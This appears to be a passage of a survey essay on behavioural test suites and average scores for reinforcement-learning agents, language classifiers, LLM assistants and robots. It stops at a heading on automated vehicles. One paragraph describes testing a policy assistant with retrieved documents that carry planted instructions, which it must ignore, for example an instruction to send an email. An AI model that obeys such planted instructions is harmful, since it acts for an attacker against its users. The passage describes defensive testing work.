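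Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) introduced bsuite in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. It is a collection of experiments that mostly judges learning algorithms rather than learned policies, although it looks like a test suite. In its memory experiment, the agent sees either −1 or +1 at the first step of an episode and must choose the matching action at the last. Episodes last from 1 to 100 steps, depending on the version, and the agent learns as it plays 10,000 of them. An algorithm whose network had a memory did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that. Two algorithms without memory learned nothing in versions longer than one step.

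The score depends on the average shortfall from perfect play over all 10,000 episodes, so an algorithm can score badly because it learned slowly, even if its final policy never makes a mistake. Osband and colleagues recommend bsuite as a diagnostic "unit-test" for algorithm developers, and it suits that purpose. To test a finished policy, a tester would have to switch off learning and check the policy's answers in new episodes.

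### A pass rate is also an average

Osband and colleagues chart their results under seven headings, such as memory and exploration. It is tempting to reduce a suite to a single pass rate instead. If n_k of a suite's n tests are of kind k, and a policy passes a fraction r_k of them, then

pass rate = Σ (n_k / n) × r_k.

The formula for mean reward has the same form, but its weights are how often each situation occurs in the evaluation episodes, whereas the weights here are how many tests the designer happened to write.

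Suppose an Overcooked suite has ten tests with a partner who stands still and ten with spare items on the counters. The designer then makes four near-copies of each idle-partner test by moving the partner to another square, and both policies treat every copy exactly like the original:

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Idle partner, 10 tests | 9 passed | 6 passed |
| Spare items, 10 tests | 5 passed | 9 passed |
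| **Pass rate, 20 tests** | **70%** | **75%** |
| Idle partner, 50 tests | 45 passed | 30 passed |
| Spare items, same 10 tests | 5 passed | 9 passed |
| **Pass rate, 60 tests** | **83%** | **65%** |

D leads in the original suite and C in the larger one, although neither policy has changed. With these results, C leads whenever idle-partner tests make up more than four-sevenths of the suite. Expanding the suite from twenty tests to sixty adds little evidence, because the forty new tests only repeat what the first ten had shown.

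This can easily happen by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues generate tests with software that fills the slots in a sentence template with every combination of the words supplied. A template with 3 negations, 4 verbs and 10 nouns gives 120 sentences. Adding 10 more nouns doubles the number of negation tests without adding a new form of negation.

One remedy is to calculate a pass rate for each kind of test and average the rates with equal weight. C then scores 70% and D 75%, however many copies of a test the designer makes. But the weights now depend on how the designer divides the tests into kinds, and splitting the idle-partner tests into two kinds would put C ahead again. Weighting each kind by its exposure (how often the situation occurs in use) would be less arbitrary, but rare situations would again count for little, as they do in the mean.

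If one policy does at least as well as the other on every kind of test, the choice of weights cannot change their ranking, and an overall pass rate is a harmless summary. If each policy is better on some kinds of test, as with C and D, developers should report the results for each kind separately unless they can justify a particular set of weights. The average should exclude tests of rules that a policy must never break, because passing a hundred politeness tests does not make up for giving away a passport number.

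## Checklist testing of language systems

Language researchers were already arguing about hand-written tests and average scores in the 1980s and 1990s. Many of their programs were parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, often using rules written by linguists. A developer could test a parser on a suite of invented sentences or on a corpus, a collection of text that people had written for other purposes.

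### Test suites against text corpora

*HP* (Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues, 1987), a test suite from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, starts with "Abrams works" and adds one complication at a time. "Abrams hired Browne" has a verb that needs an object, and "Abrams showed the office to Browne" has one that also needs a recipient. Some sentences, such as "Abrams became in the office", are deliberately ungrammatical, because a good parser should reject them.

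The European project TSNLP, which ended in March 1996, produced about 5,000 test items in each of English, French and German. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues explain that they kept the vocabulary small and the sentences short so that each item would differ from the others in a single feature. They made the ungrammatical items by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words, for example by changing "He saw the boy" to "He the boy saw".

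*The Use of Instrumentation in Grammar Engineering* gives the usual objection to testing on a corpus: its sentences neither isolate a phenomenon nor vary it systematically. If a parser fails on a thirty-word newspaper sentence, the developer still has to work out which construction caused the failure. A test suite narrows down the cause. When the company Aerospatiale ran TSNLP's French items through a commercial grammar checker, the checker did well on agreement, such as that between subject and verb, but badly on complementation, the rules about which objects and clauses a word can take.

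Balkan (1994), in *Test Suites*, recommended test suites for finding a system's faults, and corpora for measuring how well it handles real text. Critics often called suite sentences "contrived", and suites worked mainly for syntax, since meaning tends to depend on the surrounding sentences. Balkan also thought every suite needed weights for how often each phenomenon occurs in a given type of text, but TSNLP left that to future work.

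Bangalore, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Grammar & Parser Evaluation in the XTAG Project*, evaluated a large English grammar with both a test suite, TSNLP, and a corpus. They first removed 42 items that TSNLP labeled grammatical but they judged ungrammatical, including "Her and him succeed". Their parser then analyzed 61.4% of the remaining 1,367. It failed all 33 items containing "used to", which made up about one in sixteen of its failures. The XTAG Project's *TSNLP*, a page of the grammar's documentation, attributes 43.3% of the failures to missing vocabulary entries. Although the suite was meant to examine grammar, much of the failure count came from the same few missing words. Bangalore and colleagues found the suite useful for locating gaps, but not for the general evaluation that a corpus gave them.

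They also criticized the standard corpus score, which compared a parser's brackets around phrases with brackets that people had drawn. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who bought a coat with gold buttons and fur lining at the store. A parser that analyzed it in detail but attached "at the store" to "fur lining" found 60% of the correct brackets, and 63.6% of its own brackets were correct. A cruder parser that left out much of the structure found 70% of the correct brackets, and all of its own brackets were correct.

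A parser's score also depends on the choice of corpus. In *Coverage-based Evaluation of Parser Generalizability*, Kakkonen and Sutinen ran five parsers on more than 800,000 sentences. On average, the parsers produced a complete analysis for 94.4% of newspaper sentences but only 79.2% of sentences from religious books. One parser fell from 88.0% to 34.4%. The most common cause of its failures was that it could not connect an "And" or "Or" at the start of a sentence to the rest. A test suite with a few such sentences would have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to include them.

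### The CheckList matrix

Ribeiro and colleagues brought the test suite back for learned models in 2020 with a method called CheckList. The developer first draws a table with a row for each capability the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to begin with, including vocabulary, names, negation, the order of events, and working out who did what to whom.

The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. The other two types are invariance tests and directional tests. The developer writes tests for each cell where that type of test makes sense, runs the model and records the percentage of failures. A model fails an invariance test only if the predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

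Part of the table for Google's sentiment system looked like this:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

One type of test may not be enough. In the row for names, the system made no mistakes on simple labeled sentences, but replacing one place name with another changed its answer in a fifth of cases.

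Most of the labeled sentences come from templates. One of the negation templates is

I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

Suppose that the developer supplies "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first slot, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third. Combining them in every way gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences:

| Food | Flight | Service |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't love the food. | I didn't love the flight. | I didn't love the service. |
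| I didn't like the food. | I didn't like the flight. | I didn't like the service. |
| I can't say I love the food. | I can't say I love the flight. | I can't say I love the service. |
| I can't say I like the food. | I can't say I like the flight. | I can't say I like the service. |

The right label is negative for all twelve. A classifier that responds only to "love" and "like" fails 100% of them. One that handles "didn't" but not "can't say I" fails 50%, and the developer can see at once that all six failures contain "can't say I".

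### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and they got similar results the following April. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them further on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
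|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
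| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

Each quoted sentence stands for a whole set of similar ones.

BERT failed most test sentences that ended in "but it wasn't" or had a remark about Tuesday in the middle, despite doing well on negation in the film-review benchmark. BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the full benchmark, and 91.5% and 93.9% on the roughly 18% of its sentences that contain some form of negation. Anyone who saw only these scores would have concluded that both models could handle negation.

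The contrast is much weaker for RoBERTa, which passed the large majority of these tests. Both models failed on more than 95% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. But the film reviews had only positive and negative labels, so those failures are weak evidence of how the models handle negation.

BERT failed none of the plain sentences, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", so unfamiliar airline vocabulary does not explain its results. A more likely explanation is that film reviews contain clues besides negation, while the template's sentences do not. In an invented review like "The jokes don't work and the ending is dreadful", a classifier can ignore "don't" and still get the right label from "dreadful".

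Testers who control the sentence can also correct their first diagnosis of an error. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering version of BERT statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. A model that ignored "not" would have made similar numbers of mistakes in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests stereotypes about jobs.

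### HateCheck

CheckList leaves the choice of tests mostly to the developer. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) put more work into choosing tests for a single task, detecting hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. This gave them 59 candidate tests, and they kept 29. They left out humor, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful, so the test would have had no reliable oracle.

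In 18 of the tests, every sentence is hateful. The other 11 consist of harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five annotators labeled each of 3,901 sentences. Röttger and colleagues discarded the 22 on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other sentences from the same templates, which left 3,728.

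They tested two versions of BERT, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it (harmless) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
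| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All sentences | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective caught every direct threat, but it also flagged nearly all sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja scored 96.2% on those sentences, but only because it labeled almost everything harmless. That figure would be badly misleading without SiftNinja's score on threats.

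The bottom row is an overall pass rate, so it depends on the mix of tests. Hateful sentences make up 68.8% of HateCheck, so a filter that flagged everything would score 68.8%, higher than three of these four systems. In the two tweet collections, where 5% to 6% of the messages are hateful, the same filter would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

Because the templates use the same sentences for seven groups of people, researchers can also use HateCheck to compare how well a system protects each group. The first BERT model was right on 34.9% of the sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people, getting 37.1% right. The two models share an architecture, so Röttger and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data.

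### Are the sentences too artificial?

The old complaint about contrived sentences applies to templates too. Hardly anyone would write to an airline, "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that the pilot was great." If people rarely or never write a sentence, it is fair to ask why a failure on it should matter.

HateCheck's annotators could flag sentences as unrealistic, but only 23 of the 3,901 received a flag, and none received two. This suggests that few were nonsensical, but a plausible sentence can still be much tidier than what people post. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SEAHateCheck*, which adapts the suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. About 17% of the sentences that native speakers checked did not meet the study's standard, which required all three annotators to agree. The templates also missed colloquial language, so Ng and colleagues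 added machine-written sentences. Tests with slang were the hardest for the models, so using only tidier sentences would have made the models look better than they were.

The complaint mostly doesn't apply to invariance tests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested names by changing a word in real tweets to airlines, so customers had written most of the text.

Defenders answer the objection that template sentences are rare by saying that each one is meant to isolate one skill. This is a good answer if the aim is to find out what to fix. If a classifier understands "This pilot was great" and fails only when someone negates it, the developer knows where to look. The test does not show how much the fault affects performance in use, and for BERT the benchmark figures suggest that the effect was very small. BERT's accuracy was 92.7% overall and 91.5% on the 18% of sentences with negation, which implies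 about 93.0% on the rest. Bringing the sentences with negation up to that level would raise the total by less than 0.3 percentage points. The 84.8% failure rate describes one set of test sentences and does not predict how often the model would fail on film reviews.

The same weakness can do far more harm in another application. HateCheck includes replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, because people who work with victims of hate had seen moderation systems remove such replies. One interviewee described users who quote someone to call them out and then have their reply "get picked up by the system". Interviews like this don't measure how often it happens, but they show that the test covers a real problem. The objection is a good reason to keep template failure rates separate from estimates of harm, but not to skip the tests.

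### Results for newer models

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, and researchers have since run the English version on general-purpose language models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for three open models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 got 36.95% of negated hate wrong and Flan-T5 21.95%, compared with 96.2% for Perspective in the original study. Replies that quote hate showed no such improvement, with error rates of 93.75% for Llama-3, 84.81% for Flan-T5 and 76.63% for Mistral. Llama-3's nine worst tests all consist of harmless sentences, so its main problem was flagging harmless text as hateful. Ng and colleagues also found that models struggled with replies to hate and with implied hate.

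*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) takes the corpus approach to the same task, evaluating GPT-5.1, Perspective and other detectors on representative samples of posts that people had labeled. For GPT-5.1, it measures what share of the flagged posts are hateful and what share of the hateful posts the model flags. HateCheck cannot estimate either figure for a real platform. To find systematic mistakes, the researchers then read harmless posts that detectors had confidently flagged, much as Bangalore and colleagues had read the sentences their parser rejected.

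Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, applied CheckList's ideas to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with stronger models. They altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions in several ways and checked whether the models' answers stayed the same or changed as they should. When judging the messages' sentiment, the models passed 78% to 90% of the negation tests, depending on the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On the questions, they passed 60% to 68% of the negation tests without background information and 64% to 84% with it. In every condition, negation had the lowest pass rate of any alteration to the questions.

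Some of those failures may come from errors in the tests. The rule for negation requires the answer to reverse or change appropriately. One example changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to ask whether it would be "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing. If the test counts only the opposite answer as correct, a model that handles the double negative correctly fails. Other failures are harder to blame on the tests. For instance, "This software is very complicated" came out as negative, but "This software is very complex" came out as neutral. With 50 items per test, a pass rate near 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between the two models mean little.

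### Chatbots and agents

Racharak and colleagues could grade their tests automatically because they told the models to answer with a single word or label. Exact comparison with a stored answer does not work for a chatbot's free text. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, describe several substitutes. A second language model can grade the reply, but testers then have to check that model for bias and inconsistency. A program can measure how close the reply is in meaning to a reference answer, but someone has to decide how close is close enough. This is especially hard with negation, since "You can get a refund" and "You can't get a refund" differ by only one word. Testers can also generate several replies and have another system choose the best.

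Invariance tests are easier to apply when a computer can run the model's output. Ma and colleagues suggest giving a model 100 descriptions of the same programming task, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and requiring at least 95% of the resulting programs to work, though they may look quite different from one another. Ordinary unit tests still suit the conventional code around the model, such as the part that reads a file or calls an outside service.

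For a complete assistant, the rows of the matrix can be requirements instead of language skills. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes writing these requirements as tests before building the system. In the main example, an assistant answers employees' questions about company policy. It must support every statement about eligibility with an approved source, ask for missing details, refuse to reveal a colleague's protected information, and ignore instructions hidden in the documents it retrieves. The suite contains routine questions, rewordings, requests that no policy covers, and documents with planted instructions. Failing any critical requirement blocks the release, however good the other results are. Liang reports no experiments, leaving future studies to compare this approach with writing the prompt first and testing afterwards.

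Some of these requirements are easier to check than the quality of a paragraph. A tester can put a made-up employee's phone number in the database and search every reply for it. If a planted instruction tells an agent to send an email, the record of its actions shows whether it did. A person or another model has to judge whether a cited policy supports the sentence before it. Liang warns that model graders tend to prefer longer answers and can be influenced by the order of the answers, and recommends checking their verdicts against human labels.

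## Unit tests for reinforcement learning agents

A tester can check how a language model handles negation by typing a sentence, but checking how an agent handles the last brick in the video game Breakout requires setting up a wall with one brick left. That setup was hardly practical in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for research, which runs the original games in an emulator. Researchers can read the screen and the console's 1,024 bits of memory, but the bits that hold the ball's position are not labeled. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) rewrites some of the games so that a tester can stop one at any point, move or remove objects, and let a trained agent play on from there.

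### Three requirements for Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and loses a life when the ball gets past. The player wins by clearing two identical walls worth 432 points each, so the maximum score is 864. Foley and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm and settings, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The first averaged 407 points and the second 777, or 90% of the maximum.

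They then wrote down three requirements for an agent that has learned the game:

1. It quickly removes a single remaining brick, wherever the brick is.
2. It returns the ball whatever the launch angle.
3. It quickly opens a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys many of them in a short time.

The tunnel requirement came from Mnih and colleagues, who speculated in 2015 that a strong Atari agent was learning to tunnel through the wall. To test this, Foley and colleagues built walls with a tunnel complete except for one brick. They ran 30 trials for each wall and each launch angle, and gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

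Both agents coped with most launch angles. From every angle except the horizontal, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall in at least one of its 30 trials, though it cleared much less on average. No agent could pass the horizontal test, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. After vertical launches, the agent sometimes made no progress because it kept hitting the ball with the exact center of the paddle, sending it straight up and down the middle of the board.

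The agents were less consistent with single bricks. The median time to clear one ranged from about 20 steps to about 400, depending on its position, and the pattern was not symmetrical. With more training, the agents cleared more of the bricks quickly, but the slowest took as long as before.

Neither agent exploited the tunnels. The first tended to send the ball to the right side of the board and the second to the center column, whatever the wall looked like. An agent can therefore average 777 points without aiming at a nearly finished tunnel. If it keeps sending the ball up the middle, it may eventually break through there, and the score won't show whether it planned to. Both agents came from one algorithm, so this result does not show whether the agents that Mnih and colleagues described could aim.

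Later researchers have applied the idea to many more games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes over 200 small variations on Atari games, such as new colors or simpler rules, which people usually find trivial. An earlier version, *HackAtari* (2024), removed the enemies from Kangaroo and the barrels from Donkey Kong. Both games became easier for a person, but trained agents failed to walk safely to the end of the level. In Pong, agents relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. New agents trained on altered games mastered the changes, so the original agents did not fail because the tests were impossible.

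### Writing tests for Overcooked

Unlike a Breakout agent, an Overcooked agent has to deal with a partner, so Knott and colleagues looked for difficult cases both in the state of the kitchen and in the partner's behavior. They first brainstormed types of situation, such as a finished soup that nobody has delivered or a partner who has just started to learn the game. They then turned each type into one or two exact positions where it would be obvious to a person what the agent should do, and set a time limit.

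They then trained some agents and got ideas for more tests by watching the agents play and by joining in, deliberately behaving in ways unusual for a person. They also made several versions of each situation by moving the cooks and objects around, because details that should not matter can greatly change a learned policy's behavior.

The finished suite has three categories. In the first, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In the second, it depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current state. In the third, the agent has to remember what the partner has been doing, since a partner who has left the keyboard looks the same at any one moment as a partner who is about to move. These are some of the tests:

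| Category | Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on the counter |
| Unusual partners | The partner is blocking a dispenser | Take the object from a counter instead |
| | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Partners recognizable only from memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
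| | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times and recorded the share of successes. For comparison, they calculated a validation reward, the agent's average reward with 20 partners it had not trained with. Ten partners were imitations of human players, trained on a separate set of recordings. The other ten were versions of a hand-designed planner, a program that lists the jobs to be done, chooses one and works out how to do it. Its settings include how far ahead it plans, how often it pauses and how readily it steps aside.

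As a check on the tests, the researchers ran the planner in its most capable configuration. It scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on the memory tests. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A program can therefore pass most of the tests, but the same team designed the planner and the tests, so some of the planner's success may come from shared assumptions about good play.

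The 75% also suggests that passing the memory tests is weak evidence that an agent remembers anything, because the planner has almost no memory. It keeps track only of whether it has been stuck for some time. A cook that tries to do every job itself will take over from an idle partner without recognizing that the partner is idle.

### Where the tests and the reward disagreed

Agents normally start every training episode from the game's standard starting positions. Once an agent has found a good way to earn reward, it has little incentive to explore unfamiliar states, so it may fail in one, such as when somebody leaves a spare dish on the counter. Knott and colleagues instead started training episodes from states in recordings of human games. Test scores rose in nearly every category, but validation reward stayed level for agents trained with imitations of people and fell for those trained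 with planners. A developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to adopt the method.

By contrast, agents trained with ten imitations and ten planners earned clearly more validation reward than agents trained with twenty imitations, but their test scores were about the same overall. The extra reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens, where the cooks must share a corridor one person wide. The validation partners were also half imitations and half planners, which probably favored agents trained with the same mixture.

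Knott and colleagues also ran the suite on partner programs. The sharpest contrast is between the best imitation of human players for each kitchen and the planner with its settings fitted to human play.

| | Imitation | Fitted planner |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | 21% | 81% |
| Unusual partners | 45% | 74% |
| Memory tests | 29% | 53% |
| Validation reward | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The difference in reward is less than a third of a soup per game, yet the imitation agent failed about four in five of the tests with unusual states. Imitation agents tend to behave badly in states missing from the recordings, but such states evidently had little effect on this agent's reward in ordinary games.

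The fitted planner failed almost half the memory tests, even though its settings were the best match to real players. It may be a poor copy of a person, or the tests may demand more than people usually manage. Having people take the tests would help settle this. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports such a comparison for simple tasks in a simulated house, such as picking up an object or putting it near another. People did well but not perfectly.

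Some changes to training had similar effects on test scores and average reward. Training with twenty imitations instead of one raised both. Agents trained with twenty planners did no better on either measure than agents trained with one, and often did worse. Enlarging the group of planners, up to 500, slowly raised both. Some agreement is expected, since a change that makes an agent a better cook in general should improve both measures.

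Later work on Overcooked includes both behavioral tests and average scores. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) includes positions, designed by experts, in which the two cooks' paths cross. In some the agent should give way, in others the partner should, and in a third group either answer passes. The third group lets testers include some ambiguous situations, which Knott and colleagues had left out. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports average returns with other agents and with stand-ins for human players.

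### Rules for an agent's predictions

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList to an agent that plans ahead. The agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players' troops march toward each other's bases along two lanes. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings, which produce troops. A base starts with 2,000 health points and cannot regain any it loses.

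Before each purchase, the agent builds a tree of the purchases that both players might make over the next two rounds. One learned component predicts the state of the game after each round, and another estimates the chance of winning from there. Testers write rules that these predictions should never break. For example, the predicted state should not include troops that no building produces, and a base should not gain health. If testers swap the two lanes, the predictions should swap too, as in an invariance test.

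In these tests, the tester checks predictions inside the agent instead of the purchases it makes, so they are not strictly behavioral tests. The method works only if the agent's predictions are in terms people can read, such as health points and troop counts. The tester doesn't have to know the agent well, though. In the study, seven graduate students who were new to the game wrote 126 rules, 110 of which were sound or at least worth investigating.

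The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other learned agents. Its developers chose one game it had lost, with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted changes of state. In 26,540 of these predictions, about 26%, the enemy's top base gained more than five health points. In 663 states, the agent also predicted troops called immortals without a building to produce them. It made the same mistake with banelings, another kind of troop, only twice. The agent rarely bought immortals, so the developers suspected that it had too little experience with them.

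The agent's 26,540 impossible predictions did not necessarily lead to bad moves. Some of the errors may have been tiny, since five points are only 0.25% of a base's full health. Errors can also cancel out. If the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, a mistake that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't change its choice.

The developers found that the agent most often predicted impossible gains in health when its own base was weak, which may be when a wrong choice does the most harm. They examined only one game, which the agent lost, so they could not tell whether it makes fewer such errors when it wins. A more direct check would be to correct the predictions so that a base never gains health, and see whether the agent wins more often.

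### What a disagreement proves

Knott and colleagues conclude that their test suite provides information that the average reward may not. Their results support this, but a difference between the suite's scores and the average reward is not enough to make the information useful, because random scores would also differ from the average reward.

Failing a single test often clearly shows a fault, as when a cooking agent walks past a finished soup. A total score needs more support because developers use it to choose between policies. If they give up some reward for a higher test score, they are assuming that the policy will do better in real use.

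None of these three studies checked that assumption. Knott and colleagues tried pairing agents with real people in early experiments, but the players differed so much that a reliable comparison would have required a huge number of games. That difficulty was one of their reasons for writing tests, and it also makes the tests hard to validate.

A proper check would start with many policies trained in different ways. Researchers would record each policy's pass rate T and mean reward R, give the policies to real users, and measure their performance in use, U. They could then fit an equation such as

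U = a + bR + cT

to some of the policies and use it to predict U for the rest. If the predictions are better than those from R alone, the tests are adding something useful.

Individual tests allow a more specific prediction. A policy that fails the idle-partner test should lose points mainly in games where the partner goes idle. To check this, the period of use would have to be long enough for such games to occur. Otherwise, a suite of rare situations would seem useless even if every fault it revealed was real.

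### Checks against live players

The study closest to this design is *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team. The agents moved around a simulated house, followed instructions and answered questions. In the live evaluation, people gave each agent instructions for five minutes at a time and judged the results, over about 2,200 episodes per agent. The team used rank correlation to compare the resulting ranking with those from three cheaper methods. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

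| Method | What it measures | Rank correlation with live play |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | How well the agent predicts recorded human actions, on average | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | Success at tasks written by researchers and checked by a program | 0.64 |
| Replayed scenarios | Success in situations from recordings of human play, judged by people | 0.81 |

Like other averages, the log probability can hide how well the policy does at important moments, because at most moments in the recordings the player is doing nothing important. Correctly predicting "do nothing" counts as much as predicting the one grasp that completes the task.

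The scripted tasks measure particular skills, such as lifting an object, but a programmer has to decide how high an object must be to count as lifted. The tasks also cover few of the things people ask for. For the replayed scenarios, the team chose 160 moments from recordings of two people playing together. The agent follows the recording up to a chosen moment, such as just after an instruction, and then takes over. It attempts each scenario ten times, and people watch videos of the attempts and mark each as a success or a failure.

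The published p-values imply that the comparison included about 19 agents. With so few agents, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.64 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.85 and includes the figures for the other two methods. The scenarios also had an advantage because they came from the same kind of play as the live evaluation. Live play was an imperfect standard, since people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions.

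Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that hand-written tests of agents have some predictive value, and that situations taken from real interactions may have more. It is less relevant to suites like the one for Overcooked, because the scripted tasks tested common skills rather than rare situations.

The correlation also depends on how the agents were trained. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same team trained some agents directly on the six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from games in which people had tried to challenge the agent.

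*IDAT* (2024) reports a much smaller comparison, in which people generally preferred the agent with the better automatic score. With only two agents, there was an even chance of this agreement arising by luck. The automatic score also did not identify the agents' specific faults.

### Robots in simulation and in reality

Robot researchers usually test in simulators too, so they have to check whether the results carry over to real robots. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, nearly all the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time. On real robots, the same policies' performance ranged from poor to good.

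Jain and colleagues then filmed six real scenes, rebuilt them in a simulator and trained the policies a little more on other simulated scenes. The new scores correlated with real performance at 0.9 on average and 0.81 in the worst scene, though the comparison covered only a handful of policies.

Scores from other simulators have since correlated strongly with those from *RoboArena* (2025), where a network of evaluators compares pairs of policies on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical robot with a learned model of the world, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for picking up objects, but the results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for a broader set of tasks.

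These figures show that a good simulator can predict a policy's average performance on a real robot, but not that a suite of deliberately difficult situations can. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends treating a simulated score as a measure of real performance only after it has agreed with real trials, and the same standard makes sense for test suites.

Several recent suites take tasks that policies already do well and change one thing at a time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, vary seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the hardware set-up. These are its success rates for three policies on one group of tasks, before and after a change to the position of the robot's base:

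| Policy | Normal set-up | Base moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 96.0% | 77.8% |
| OFT-Plus | 96.6% | 58.4% |

The normal scores differ by at most 2.4 percentage points, but the scores after the change differ by up to 31. Someone who expects to move the robot between workbenches would learn much more from the second column.

A policy can also change its behavior too little. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* found that high-scoring policies failed after trivial changes to the surroundings but did not change their behavior when the meaning of their task changed. An invariance test would detect only the first fault, so a suite also needs pairs of instructions that call for different actions.

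*NEBULA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) organizes its tests by skill, as CheckList does, with easy, medium and hard versions of each. Most of the policies tested were good at recognizing objects and following instructions, but all of them scored close to zero when the goal or the scene changed during the task. The tests ran only in simulation.

Programs that check whether a robot succeeded can also be wrong. When people reviewed recordings for *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), they found that an existing test suite had passed some runs by mistake, including some in which the object was already inside its target container.

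## Scenario-based testing of automated vehicles

Robotics researchers can check a simulator by running the same policies on a real arm, but real trials of a car take place among other people, and the car's worst failures are rare. In 2013, American drivers had 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Estimating an aggregate score that low takes a great deal of driving.

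### Proving safety by driving

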